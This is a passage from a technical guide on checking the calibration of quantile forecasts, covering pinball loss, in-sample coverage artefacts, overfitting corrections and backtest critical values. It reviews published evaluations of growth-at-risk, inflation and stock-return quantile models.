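A forecaster gains nothing in calibration tests by narrowing the distribution when she has good information. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible subject to calibration. Pinball loss averaged over dates and quantile levels reflects both calibration and sharpness. At each level, the expected loss is smallest at the true quantile, so the true set of quantiles has the lowest expected average loss under any positive weights on the levels.

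Averaged over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubled, pinball loss gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which can also be written in terms of the distribution function:

2 ∫₀¹ ρ_τ(y − Q(τ)) dτ = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

We can see why by starting with the quantiles above the outcome y. Each has a loss of (1 − τ)(Q(τ) − y), which is 1 − τ for every unit of distance between y and Q(τ). At a point z above y, this loss comes from the levels between F(z) and 1, whose quantiles lie above z. Integrating 1 − τ over these levels gives [1 − F(z)]²/2, and doubling it gives the integrand on the right. The same argument works for the quantiles below y.

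A small set of levels only approximates the CRPS. For a correct normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2, the expected CRPS is 1.13, but twice the average loss at the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 is 0.99. Scores from different sets of levels are therefore not comparable. The forecaster can approximate the CRPS more closely by weighting each level by the range of probabilities it represents.

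Average loss alone doesn't reveal whether a forecast is miscalibrated or uninformative. Gneiting and Resin separate the two by comparing the forecast with two others. One is the recalibrated forecast, which is the τ-quantile of the outcome given the original forecast's value. The other is the long-run τ-quantile, the same on every date. Then

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

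Miscalibration is the loss that recalibration would remove. Discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast beats the long-run quantile, and uncertainty is the loss of the long-run quantile itself. For 0.05-quantile forecasts in the model Y = μ + ε, the components are:

| Forecast | Loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ − 1.645 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.146 |
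| −2.326 | 0.146 | 0 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 2μ − 2.326 | 0.146 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| μ − 1 | 0.133 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.146 |

In this split, the miscalibration of 2μ − 2.326 exactly offsets its discrimination, and the constant −2.326 has neither, so the two forecasts have the same loss.

Miscalibration has two parts. The first is the loss that the forecaster could remove by adding the same constant to every forecast, and it is zero when average coverage is correct. The second is the loss that remains after that shift. The miscalibration of μ − 1 is entirely of the first kind, since subtracting 0.645 makes the forecast perfect. Adding a constant to 2μ − 2.326 would not reduce its loss, because its average coverage is already 5%.

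With real data, the forecaster has to estimate the recalibrated forecast. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, this time across dates at a single level. They sort the dates by forecast value and merge neighbouring groups of outcomes until the groups' τ-quantiles never fall as the forecast rises.

This guarantees that estimated miscalibration and discrimination are never negative. But the procedure fits the same outcomes that it evaluates, so even a perfect forecast will usually show some miscalibration. The problem is worst in the tails. At level 0.05, the quantile of any group of up to 20 outcomes is its lowest outcome. With 100 growth forecasts, the recalibrated line may therefore depend on a handful of quarters.

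Averaging the components over levels gives the same split for the whole set of quantiles. Average miscalibration is zero if and only if each quantile is autocalibrated given its own value, so this measure would also show no miscalibration in the quartiles of A, B and C.

A forecast with poor coverage can also have a lower loss than a calibrated one. The forecast μ − 1 has an average loss of 0.133, against 0.146 for the calibrated constant, although outcomes fall at or below μ − 1 16% of the time instead of 5%. A forecaster who compared the two on average loss alone would choose μ − 1. Unless she recalibrated it, growth would fall below her published growth-at-risk figure about three times as often as she claimed.

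## Why in-sample checks pass where forecasts fail

The minimisation that fits a quantile regression produces correct coverage in the estimation data whether or not the model is any good, so that coverage is not evidence for the model. Fitted values will also pass several calibration tests automatically.

### What the minimisation forces

Take a fitted line at level τ that includes an intercept. Let n₋, n₀ and n₊ be the numbers of observations below the line, exactly on it and above it, out of n in total. Now raise the intercept by a tiny amount ε. Each observation above the line costs τε less, and each of the others costs (1 − τ)ε more. The line already minimises the total loss, so the change cannot be negative:

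(1 − τ)(n₋ + n₀) − τn₊ ≥ 0, or n₋ + n₀ ≥ τn.

Lowering the intercept gives n₋ ≤ τn in the same way. Together,

τ ≤ (share of outcomes at or below the line) ≤ τ + n₀/n.

When the outcome is continuous, the line usually passes through as many observations as it has coefficients. The growth forecaster has two coefficients and 76 observations in her first window, so τn is 3.8 at the 0.05 level. Two or three observations must lie below her line and two on it, which makes in-sample coverage either 5.3% or 6.6%. Kupiec's statistic is then at most 0.36, below the critical value of 3.84, so the test could not reject even if she replaced the financial conditions index with random numbers.

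A similar condition holds for each predictor. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, express it through a weight η_t for each observation. The weight is τ above the line, −(1 − τ) below it and somewhere between these values on it. At the minimum,

Σ η_t = 0 and Σ η_t x_t = 0

for every predictor x. Away from the line, η_t is simply τ minus the hit indicator, so in-sample hits are almost uncorrelated with every predictor. They are also almost uncorrelated with the fitted quantile, which is a weighted sum of the predictors. A dynamic quantile test that uses only a constant, the forecast and the regression's own predictors therefore gives a statistic close to zero.

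The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression is even less informative in sample. It estimates α and β by minimising the pinball loss of α + βx_t′b̂, where b̂ holds the fitted coefficients. Every candidate is a linear function of the predictors, and b̂ already gives the lowest loss of all such functions. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 therefore minimise the loss, and the regression returns exactly these values if the solution is unique.

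In-sample PITs are nearly uniform for the same reason. If the fitted quantiles do not cross, the distribution function of the PITs is within n₀/n of the diagonal at every estimated level. For the growth forecaster, this gap is at most 2.6 percentage points, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 76 observations rejects only at a gap of at least 15.6 points. This helps explain why single-peaked and multi-peaked densities for US growth, both built from quantiles fitted to the full sample, passed a PIT test over that sample.

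Gneiting and Resin prove a general link between minimising a score and unconditional calibration, which also covers least squares, where the residuals average zero. For in-sample fit they propose the coefficient

R* = (discrimination − miscalibration)/uncertainty,

which equals one minus the ratio of the model's loss to the loss of the long-run quantile. In sample, a regression with an intercept can always reproduce that constant quantile, so R* cannot be negative, and adding a predictor can never lower it. On new data it can be negative, and adding a predictor often lowers it.

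### In-sample tests that can still fail

An in-sample test is informative if it concerns patterns that the minimisation does not remove. The forecaster can, for example, run a dynamic quantile test with a variable z_t that is not in the regression, such as an earlier hit or an omitted predictor. She then needs a different variance, because the coefficients have already adjusted to the same outcomes. In large samples,

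Σ z_t(fitted hit_t − τ) ≈ Σ (z_t − Γx_t)(true hit_t − τ),

where a true hit is an outcome at or below the line that unlimited data would give. The term Γx_t is the part of z_t that a regression on the predictors explains, with each date weighted by the density of the outcome at the quantile. If the model is correct and hits are independent, the variance is τ(1 − τ)Σ(z_t − Γx_t)². Engle and Manganelli use a correction of this kind for their in-sample test. The uncorrected variance, τ(1 − τ)Σz_t², is usually too large, so the test rejects too rarely. If z_t is already one of the predictors, z_t − Γx_t is zero and there is nothing left to test.

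Rothe and Wied (2012), in *Misspecification Testing in a Class of Conditional Distributional Models*, test the whole distribution without choosing extra variables. Their test relies on the gap

D(y, x) = (1/n) Σ [1{Y_i ≤ y} − F̂(y|X_i)] 1{X_i ≤ x},

where F̂ is the distribution function implied by the fitted quantiles. For growth, this might compare the number of quarters with growth below 1% and an index below zero with the number that the model implies. The test statistic is the sum of D(Y_i, X_i)² over the observations. A straight line fitted to a curved quantile has the right number of hits in total, but too many at some values of the predictor and too few at others. The gap D picks up these differences.

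Rothe and Wied use a bootstrap to get the critical value. They draw predictor values from the data, generate outcomes from the fitted quantiles at random levels, then refit the model and recompute the statistic. On US wage data, the test often rejected linear quantile regressions, even with many predictors and moderate samples. It usually did not reject distributional regression, which directly models the probability that the outcome falls below each threshold. Wage quantiles are very flat near the legal minimum wage, so straight lines may fit badly there.

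Rothe and Wied's test assumes independent observations, as does Escanciano and Goh's related test when applied to ordinary quantile regression. For time series, Escanciano and Velasco (2010), in *Specification tests of parametric dynamic conditional quantiles*, test a continuous range of quantile levels together and obtain critical values by recomputing the statistic on subsamples. Horvath, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A consistent specification test for dynamic quantile models*, use a flexible regression to estimate how the hit probability varies with the available information, and test whether it ever departs from τ.

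In-sample PITs can also be useful when a model does not fit each quantile separately. *Nonparametric conditional density specification testing and quantile estimation* tests the PITs of a fitted conditional model against a flexible family of densities, and the test's critical values need no correction for estimation.

These tests can reveal a wrong functional form before the forecaster issues a forecast. But passing them is evidence only about the model during the estimation period, so her estimated coefficients may still be too inaccurate to give correct coverage on new data.

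### How overfitting reduces coverage

Estimation errors that average to zero across forecasts still distort coverage. In an earlier example, the 0.05-quantile forecast had coverage of 12.6% when it was half a standard deviation too high and 1.6% when it was half a standard deviation too low. If each error occurs on half of the dates, average coverage is 7.1% instead of 5%, because the distribution function is curved.

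Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the size of this effect for a correct linear model. They assume normal predictors and an error that is independent of them, with any smooth density. With d predictors, not counting the intercept, and n observations, coverage on new data is approximately

τ − (τ − ½)d/n

when both numbers are large and d/n is small. At τ = 0.9, with 30 predictors and 300 observations, this is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86.

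The shape of the error distribution drops out because two effects partly cancel. Let f be the density of the error at the true quantile and f′ its slope. At a new date, errors in the fitted slopes shift the forecast by a random amount with mean zero and variance (d/n)τ(1 − τ)/f². The curvature of the distribution function turns this into an average change in coverage of

(d/n)τ(1 − τ)f′/(2f²).

Bai and colleagues also derive the systematic error in the fitted intercept, which changes coverage by

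−(d/n)τ(1 − τ)f′/(2f²) − (τ − ½)d/n.

When we add the two expressions, the terms with f′ cancel, leaving −(τ − ½)d/n. In the example above with normal errors, the slopes account for 3.3 of the four lost percentage points and the intercept for 0.7.

Below the median the sign reverses, so the 0.05-quantile has too many hits. With 76 observations, the formula gives coverage of 5.6% for one predictor and 10.9% for ten. The figure for one predictor is only a rough guide, since the theory is for large numbers of predictors. Still, overfitting is unlikely to be the main problem for a forecaster who uses only the financial index, but adding several more predictors could double her hit rate.

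Gibbs and colleagues simulated forecasts of the 0.9-quantile with 300 observations and normal errors. With one predictor, about 10% of new outcomes exceeded the forecast, which is the correct share. The share was visibly too high with 15 and 30 predictors, and above 20% with 90. The formula gives 12% for 15 predictors, 14% for 30 and 22% for 90.

Real data fit the formula less closely. Bai and colleagues ran a linear 0.9-quantile regression on a US medical expenditure survey with 139 predictors and d/n = 0.2. Coverage on new data was 87.2%, while the formula predicts 82%. The formula overstates the bias, perhaps because the survey's predictors are far from independent normal variables. A wrong functional form does not explain the shortfall from 90%, since coverage was still 87.0% when they replaced the outcomes with artificial ones from a linear model.

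With many more predictors than observations, the fitted line can pass through every observation. Then n₀ equals n, and the in-sample bounds allow any coverage. Bai and colleagues prove that, for symmetric errors, the solution that gradient descent reaches has coverage of about 50% on new data, whatever quantile level the forecaster chose.

### Correcting the coverage bias

One remedy is to run the regression at a more extreme level a, chosen so that coverage on new data comes out at τ. Setting a − (a − ½)d/n equal to τ and solving gives

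a = (τ − d/(2n))/(1 − d/n).

For τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944, and substituting it back into the formula gives 0.9. Gibbs and colleagues print a different denominator, 1 − d/(2n), which gives an adjusted level of 0.895. That denominator must be a mistake, because a level below 0.9 would lower coverage further.

The adjustment is possible only while a stays between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.9, a reaches 1 when d/n is 0.2. At τ = 0.05, a reaches 0 when d/n is 0.1, so with 76 observations the forecaster could use at most seven predictors.

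Gibbs and colleagues instead choose the level by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each observation in turn, refits the line and checks whether the removed outcome lies at or below it. This would normally take n regressions. They prove that a single fit is enough, apart from ties, because an outcome lies below the line fitted without it exactly when its weight η_t in that single fit is negative. The share of negative weights therefore estimates coverage on new data.

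In their simulations, adjusting the level restored coverage for d/n up to 0.1. At higher ratios, even levels close to 1 did not restore it. They therefore add a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients by penalising their squares, and tune it together with the level. When several penalties give the right leave-one-out coverage, they choose the one whose hits are least correlated with the predictors.

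They also propose two other corrections:

- The additive adjustment fixes the intercept at a constant c and re-estimates only the slopes. Leave-one-out coverage determines c, again with a ridge penalty.
- Dual thresholding adds the new date to the sample with a guessed outcome y and refits the regression. The new observation's weight rises with y. The forecast is the highest y whose weight stays at or below the τ-quantile of the weights in the original fit. This requires extra computation for every forecast.

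Gibbs and colleagues tested the methods on crime rates in US communities, with 400 training observations, and on the number of times readers shared news articles, with 200. They used random subsets of the predictors, with up to 99 for crime and 55 for news. As the number of predictors grew, the 90% intervals from ordinary quantile regression contained less than 90% of outcomes, while all three corrections had accurate coverage. The level and additive adjustments gave the shortest intervals. Dual thresholding gave wider intervals, but its misses were less correlated with the predictors.

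These experiments split the data at random, so the training and test observations came from the same population. The growth forecaster cannot assume this about her past and future data. Leave-one-out coverage is also too optimistic for her year-ahead outcomes, because neighbouring outcomes overlap. Along with each held-out observation, she should leave out at least the three neighbours on each side, which means refitting the regression for each one she tests.

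### When the test period differs from the estimation period

**Predictors in a new range.** In-sample coverage is an average over the conditions that happened to occur. Suppose that the true 0.05-quantile is curved and the fitted line has these hit rates:

| Financial conditions | Share of estimation sample | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20% | 11% |
| Average | 60% | 1% |
| Tight | 20% | 11% |

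Total coverage is 5%, and hits are uncorrelated with the index, as the minimisation requires. But coverage will be 1% in a calm decade and 11% in a long spell of tight conditions, even though the forecaster has seen every index value in both periods before. Outside the range of values seen, the error can grow with distance from that range, and no in-sample test can measure it.

**Changing relationships.** Suppose that growth has a constant mean, with a standard deviation of 3 points in the first half of the estimation sample and 2 in the second. The pooled 0.05-quantile is 4.18 points below the mean. Coverage is 8.2% in the first half, 1.8% in the second and 5% overall. If the calmer regime continues, out-of-sample coverage will be 1.8%. The forecaster could detect this shift in sample by comparing hit rates before and after a date, since the minimisation does not balance hits over time,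 but no in-sample check can detect a change that happens after the sample ends.

**Revised data.** A model estimated on revised data still has to use the figures available on the forecast date. The variance of the real-time financial index is 0.16 higher than that of the revised index. Suppose the difference between the two series is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. At the earlier slope of −3, this noise moves the 0.05-quantile forecast by a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If growth depends on the revised index and has a standard deviation of 2 points around its median, the share of outcomes below the forecast rises from 5% to 7.9%. In an evaluation on revised data, that share would still be 5%. Estimating the line on real-time values would reduce the problem, because the fitted slope would then allow for the noise.

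**Models chosen after the test period.** Suppose a forecaster tries 20 models, each with a true hit rate of 10% at the 0.05 level. The chance that a given model has four or fewer hits in 80 independent forecasts is 8.8%. If the models' hits are independent of each other, the chance that at least one model has four or fewer is 84%. If she reports only that model, its observed coverage will be 5% or less. Real models resemble each other, so the chance is lower in practice, but the reported coverage is still biased downward.

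She may make this mistake without running 20 models herself. Interest in financial conditions as a predictor of growth increased after the 2008 crisis, so a test period that includes 2008 is not entirely new evidence for a model based on those conditions. Only forecasts issued before the outcomes are known avoid this problem completely.

### Estimation error and critical values

Even on new data and with a correct model, estimation error can make the usual critical values wrong. Suppose that the estimation sample of R observations happens to contain unusually many low outcomes, so that the true line has a hit rate of τ + e there. The fitted line must leave a share of about τ beneath it, so it moves down, and its coverage on future data falls by about e. If the forecaster never re-estimates the line, this error affects all P of her forecasts. Her observed coverage then reflects chance in both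 samples, and its variance is

τ(1 − τ)/P + τ(1 − τ)/R = [τ(1 − τ)/P](1 + P/R).

The usual test includes only the first term on the left.

Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, derive the variance for a general model under each estimation rule. For a linear quantile regression with an intercept, their formula gives a factor of 1 + P/R for a fixed window and exactly 1 for an expanding one. For a rolling window, the factor is 1 − (P/R)²/3 if P is no larger than R, and 2R/(3P) otherwise. The table shows how often the usual coverage test, at the 5% significance level, would reject a correct model in large samples:

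| P/R | Fixed window | Expanding window | Rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 25.8% | 5.0% | 0.1% |

A rolling window makes the test too lenient because each outcome soon enters the estimation sample. The fitted quantile line moves down after a run of hits (outcomes below the line) and up after a run without them. When the number of forecasts, P, is much larger than the window length, R, average coverage follows largely from the minimisation, as it does in sample.

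Escanciano and Olmo also simulated daily returns with changing volatility, estimating the model once on 250 days and evaluating it on 500. For low quantiles, the uncorrected coverage test rejected the correct model up to about 14% of the time. Their correction brought rejection rates closer to 5%, although the large-sample approximation remained poor at the 0.01-quantile. Tests for correlation between hits also need a correction. Engle and Manganelli's out-of-sample test has none, because they assume that the evaluation sample is negligible in size relative to the estimation sample.

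These corrections apply to tests of the model, while the usual variance is appropriate for testing the forecasts as issued. The theory also assumes that the relationship is stable and that forecasts are made one period ahead. Year-ahead forecasts need a further correction because their outcomes overlap.

### Building a distribution from in-sample errors

A recent comparison seems to favour in-sample errors. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, turned point forecasts into distributions for 14,407 monthly series, up to a year ahead. They used three standard forecasting models and four ways of converting past errors into quantiles, including a quantile regression of the outcome on the point forecast.

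For each combination they compared two sources of errors. The in-sample errors are the residuals of the model fitted to all data up to the forecast date. The out-of-sample errors come from one-month-ahead forecasts by models that they re-estimated every month. The table shows how much each version of the quantile regression reduced the CRPS relative to the model's own normal distribution:

| Forecasting model | In-sample errors | Out-of-sample errors |
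|---|---|---|
| Theta | 4.59% | 3.48% |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.52% | 2.30% |
| ARIMA | 4.53% | 3.91% |

Across all methods, in-sample errors gave the better average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, all except quantile regression with exponential smoothing. Re-estimating the models every month also took roughly 200 times as long.

Zaborowski and colleagues scored every distribution on the final 12 months of each series, which they had not used to construct it, so their results do not show that forecasters can check calibration in sample. They also rescaled the in-sample residuals to match each model's estimate of its forecast uncertainty, an estimate that already allows for the number of parameters. Each model had around 300 observations, so overfitting was probably mild.

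The out-of-sample versions in the comparison were also based on 72 fewer errors. Some of their errors came from models estimated on only six years of data, which may forecast less accurately than the current model. In-sample errors can therefore be a good basis for a distribution when the model is small and the forecaster corrects their scale. With 30 predictors and 300 observations, uncorrected in-sample errors would be too small.

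### A procedure for checking forecasts

The forecaster can combine these checks with the earlier tests in the following order:

1. **Freeze the forecasts.** She saves each set of quantiles before the outcome is known, together with the data vintage and the code. She also decides in advance which GDP release will count as the outcome, which tests she will run and at what significance levels. If she has to simulate past forecasts, she chooses the model on earlier data and evaluates it once on the final stretch.
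2. **Check the order.** She records how often and how deeply the original quantiles cross, and whether the predictors were outside their estimation range on those dates. She then sorts the quantiles and keeps both versions, because sorting can change coverage.
3. **Check coverage.** She compares the hit rate with τ at each level, using a variance that allows for overlapping horizons. If she is testing the model, she also corrects for the estimation window. She reports hit rates for separate periods as well as for the whole sample.
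4. **Check conditional calibration.** She regresses outcomes on the forecast quantiles and tests whether variables known at the forecast date predict the hits.
5. **Check the density.** She constructs it from the sorted quantiles, states how she chose the tails, and examines the PITs and the log score. If the quantiles passed the earlier steps and the density fails, the interpolation or the tails are the likeliest cause.

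If she changes the model after any of these steps, she needs new outcomes to test the revised version.

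## Results for economic growth, inflation and market risk

Published evaluations rarely include all five of these checks. Most compare the average loss of competing models, which ranks the models but doesn't test whether any of them has correct coverage. Crossing rates are reported even less often, because forecasters usually sort the quantiles or smooth them into a density before evaluating them.

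### Quantile regression and volatility models for growth

In their 2019 growth-at-risk paper in the *American Economic Review*, Adrian and colleagues used an expanding window and revised data to forecast quantiles one and four quarters ahead for 1993 to 2015. They found these out-of-sample quantiles very similar to those from the full sample. They also examined predictive scores and PITs, and described the out-of-sample performance as strong.

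The similarity shows that the coefficients changed little as new data arrived. It is weaker evidence of coverage, because the minimisation puts about 5% of outcomes below the full-sample 0.05-quantile over the whole of 1973 to 2015, but not necessarily over the later years alone. The evaluation period had 92 quarters, so a correct one-quarter-ahead 0.05-quantile would produce only four or five hits. The PITs come from the fitted skewed t-distribution, so they could not reveal whether the regression quantiles crossed.

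Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared quantile regressions with GARCH models in 24 OECD countries. A GARCH model forecasts the variance of the next shock from the size of the last one. In the most common version, GARCH(1,1),

σ²_{t+1} = ω + αe_t² + βσ_t²,

where e_t is the latest forecast error and ω, α and β are constants. The quantile forecast is then

q_{t+1}(τ) = m_{t+1} + σ_{t+1}z_τ,

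where m is the forecast mean and z_τ is the τ-quantile of the standardised shocks. These forecasts cannot cross, since σ is positive and z_τ rises with τ.

Brownlees and Souza compared GARCH models with quantile regressions that used several proposed measures of downside risk, including the financial conditions index. The two approaches performed similarly out of sample, and GARCH(1,1) was, if anything, more accurate. This is a serious challenge to quantile regression, because a GARCH model does not need a financial index. It also moves the upper and lower quantiles symmetrically around the mean, so the upper quantiles stay still only if the mean falls as volatility rises. These results give no sign that modelling each quantile separately improved the forecasts, although the asymmetry that Adrian and colleagues found may be real.

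One possible reason is that a volatility model uses every observation to estimate the tail. Suppose growth is normal and independent over time, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 76 observations, the sample 0.05-quantile has a standard error of 0.48 points. If the forecaster estimates the mean and standard deviation and computes the quantile from them, the standard error is 0.35 points. The second method needs about half as many observations for the same precision, but it is biased if growth is not normal.

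### Do financial conditions give a warning?

*When Is Growth at Risk?* (Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether financial variables add anything to other timely information. The researchers studied 13 advanced economies and ran a fully real-time exercise with the flexible method of Adrian and colleagues. Because financial indices move closely with indices of real activity, the researchers separated a global factor, for what real and financial variables share, from a financial factor, for the remaining financial information.

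The financial factor added little to forecasts of the growth distribution, and no predictor gave robust and precise advance warning of tail risks. The early release of financial data did not change this, because business surveys come out almost as early. In early 2020, models with financial variables detected the downward shift in the growth distribution sooner, but no model came close to predicting the size of the pandemic recession.

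This conclusion seems to conflict with Amburgey and McCracken's real-time results, in which the index clearly lowered pinball loss in the lower tail. Both findings can hold if the index mainly summarises bad news that is also available in other data. The index can then improve a small model but add little to one that already includes monthly surveys and production data.

Evidence from other designs is mixed. Alessandri, Del Vecchio and Miglietta (2019), in *Financial conditions and 'growth at risk' in Italy*, found that contractions typically follow spikes in financial distress, but that using this relationship for out-of-sample forecasts "is not trivial". Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Financial Conditions Indices and Growth-at-Risk*, built separate indices for different quantiles of US growth, each weighted to move with its target quantile. Their density forecasts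 were considerably better than those of competing models. Choosing information separately for each quantile can also make the quantile forecasts cross, as in the earlier lasso results, so forecasters who use such indices need to check that the forecasts are in the right order.

### Comparing models by conditional coverage

Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, compare models by coverage instead of pinball loss. Let X contain the predictors of all the competing models. The conditional coverage of model j is

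C_j(x) = P(Y ≤ q_j | X = x),

and its coverage error is C_j(x) − τ. The better model is the one with the smaller average squared coverage error.

For example, suppose one model's 0.1-quantile has a hit rate of 2% when financial conditions are loose and 18% when they are tight, and both states are equally common. Its overall coverage is exactly 10%, so Kupiec's test would not reject it, but the average squared difference between its hit rate in each state and 10% is 0.0064. Another model with a hit rate of 12% in both states has an average squared error of only 0.0004, so it ranks better on this measure.

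The test for two models works as follows:

1. Estimate both quantile regressions once, on the first part of the sample.
2. For each evaluation date, compute the share of outcomes in the evaluation period that lie at or below that date's forecast quantile. Dates with similar predictor values count most, and dates with very different values do not count. This gives Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂.
3. Add up (Ĉ₁ − τ)² − (Ĉ₂ − τ)² over the P evaluation dates and divide by √P. A positive value favours model 2.
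4. Obtain critical values from a wild bootstrap, which multiplies each date's contribution by a random number to imitate sampling noise. The bootstrap allows for error in both the coefficients and the estimated coverage.

The test only compares models with each other, so the better model can still be badly calibrated. It compares the models at the limiting values of their coefficients, not the forecasts as issued. Quantile crossing does not affect the result because the test scores each quantile level separately.

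Corradi and colleagues applied the test to US data from January 1971 to February 2023. The benchmark regresses future growth on current growth and the financial conditions index. The main competitor replaces the index with stock market volatility, and three others use global activity, the term spread (the gap between long and short interest rates) or house prices. They evaluated the last 120 quarters for GDP and the last 360 months for industrial production, at the levels 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The table gives p-values against the hypothesis that the benchmark is as good:

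| Competitor and level | GDP, 1 quarter | GDP, 4 quarters | Production, 3 months | Production, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock volatility, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Stock volatility, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Stock volatility, 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Stock volatility, all three | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| All four competitors, all three | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

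No competitor beats the benchmark for GDP. For industrial production three months ahead, stock volatility beats it at the 10% significance level, though the evidence weakens once the test allows for all four competitors. Corradi and colleagues suggest that the quarterly series are too short to detect a difference that appears in the monthly data. The monthly result could also be due to chance, given the many comparisons, or to a difference between industrial production and GDP.

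Their simulations support the point about short samples. They compared a benchmark whose predictor had nothing to do with the outcome with a competitor whose predictor explained half of its variance. The table shows how often the test detected this very large difference at the 10% significance level:

| Forecasts evaluated | Level 0.1 | Level 0.2 | Level 0.3 | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
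| 120 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 53.7% | 58.5% |
| 240 | 27.7% | 74.8% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| 480 | 64.7% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

With 120 forecasts at level 0.1, the test rejects no more often than one that ignores the data and rejects at random 10% of the time. Its failure to reject for GDP is therefore almost no evidence that the financial conditions index is as good as the alternatives in the tail. Corradi and colleagues did not try the 0.05-quantile, where power would probably be even lower.

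### Stock returns at three levels and ten horizons

Daily financial data provide more observations. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* applies its joint Mincer–Zarnowitz test to S&P 500 returns from January 2000 to June 2022. The forecasts come from a GARCH(1,1) model with Student t shocks, for horizons of one to ten trading days and the levels 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. The estimation window starts at about 3,000 days and expands, leaving 2,625 days for evaluation. The quantiles at each horizon come from a single set of simulated returns, so they cannot cross.

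The test rejects autocalibration with a p-value of 0.01. Every estimated intercept is negative and every slope is below 1. Suppose the intercept were −0.5 and the slope 0.8. Recalibration would then change a forecast 0.01-quantile of −2% to −2.1%, so the original forecast understates the risk. It would change a forecast of −6% to −5.3%, so that forecast overstates the risk. The actual forecasts likewise understated risk in calm markets and overstated it in turbulent ones.

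The result held with a rolling window, with the COVID-19 period excluded, and for a GARCH model that lets falls in prices raise volatility more than rises do. Tests of a single combination of level and horizon gave less clear results, and some found no strong evidence of a problem. A bank that tested only one of those combinations could have concluded that the model was well calibrated.

The 0.01-quantile contributes 48% of the joint statistic and the 0.05-quantile 19%. The ten-day horizon contributes almost three times as much as the one-day horizon. Part of the difference between quantile levels may arise because extreme quantiles are noisier. The evaluation sample is also nearly as large as the first estimation sample, so the test's theory applies only loosely.

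A GARCH model can therefore match or beat quantile regression on accuracy and still be wrong in a predictable way.

### Real activity and inflation

The same paper tests quantile regressions for four monthly US series from January 1984 to December 2019. Each regression uses the latest value of the series and the financial conditions index. The horizons run from 1 to 12 months and the levels are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Half of the 432 months form the first estimation window, which then expands, and the other half form the evaluation sample. The table gives p-values for the basic test and for an augmented version that adds the other three series to the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression:

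| Series | Basic test | Augmented test |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| Core consumption prices (without food and energy) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Industrial production | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| Employment | 0.308 | 0.350 |

A joint test of all four series gives a p-value of 0.067. The forecasts fail only for the two price series, and the failure is clear only for core consumption prices. A plausible explanation is that inflation was generally higher earlier in the sample than later, so coefficients estimated on the earlier years put the quantiles in the wrong place.

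The results for industrial production and employment are encouraging, but they do not cover quantile levels below 0.1, and failing to reject calibration with 216 forecasts does not prove it. The evaluation sample is again too large relative to the estimation sample for the theory to apply strictly. The test also does not check whether the quantiles, which came from separate regressions, are in the right order.

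Szendrei and Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Momentum Informed Inflation-at-Risk*, tried to improve inflation forecasts by letting the coefficients depend on the latest change in inflation, which they call its momentum. They use quarterly US data from 1973 to 2022, and their predictors are past inflation, GDP growth, import prices and the financial conditions index. For each forecast, their method gives the most weight to past quarters with similar momentum. It also constrains the quantiles to stay in order within the estimation sample.

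They started with 100 quarters and expanded the window by one quarter at a time. Because the constraint does not guarantee order at new dates, they sorted the forecasts of every model before scoring them, and they give no crossing rate. The table shows the average quantile score with equal weights on the levels, where lower is better:

| Model | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
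| Ordinary quantile regression | 0.222 | 0.363 |
| With a non-crossing constraint | 0.222 | 0.362 |
| Momentum, same slopes at every level | 0.221 | 0.330 |
| Momentum, different slopes | 0.221 | 0.326 |

The models forecast inflation almost equally well one quarter ahead. Four quarters ahead, conditioning on momentum reduces the score by about 10%. Nearly all of this gain remains when the slopes are the same at every quantile level, a restriction that removes most of the flexibility of quantile regression but also prevents the quantiles from crossing.

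The models with better scores were still miscalibrated in parts of the distribution. One quarter ahead, the PITs of all the models fell outside their confidence band in the lower tail, which covers unusually low inflation. Calibration was generally better four quarters ahead, although the PITs of the momentum model with different slopes still fell outside the band at the very lowest quantile levels. Szendrei and Bhattacharjee used an expanding window, so they treat the bands as only a rough guide.

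### Quantile vector autoregressions for 112 series

In the broadest evaluation, the Bank of Canada paper *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting*, Surprenant (2025) forecast 112 monthly US series from 1980 to mid-2022, a period with six recessions. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several variables together from their past values. The quantile version replaces each equation with quantile regressions, in this case at 100 quantile levels. Surprenant paired every series with the financial conditions index and used one lag and a rolling window of 400 months, shorter at the start.

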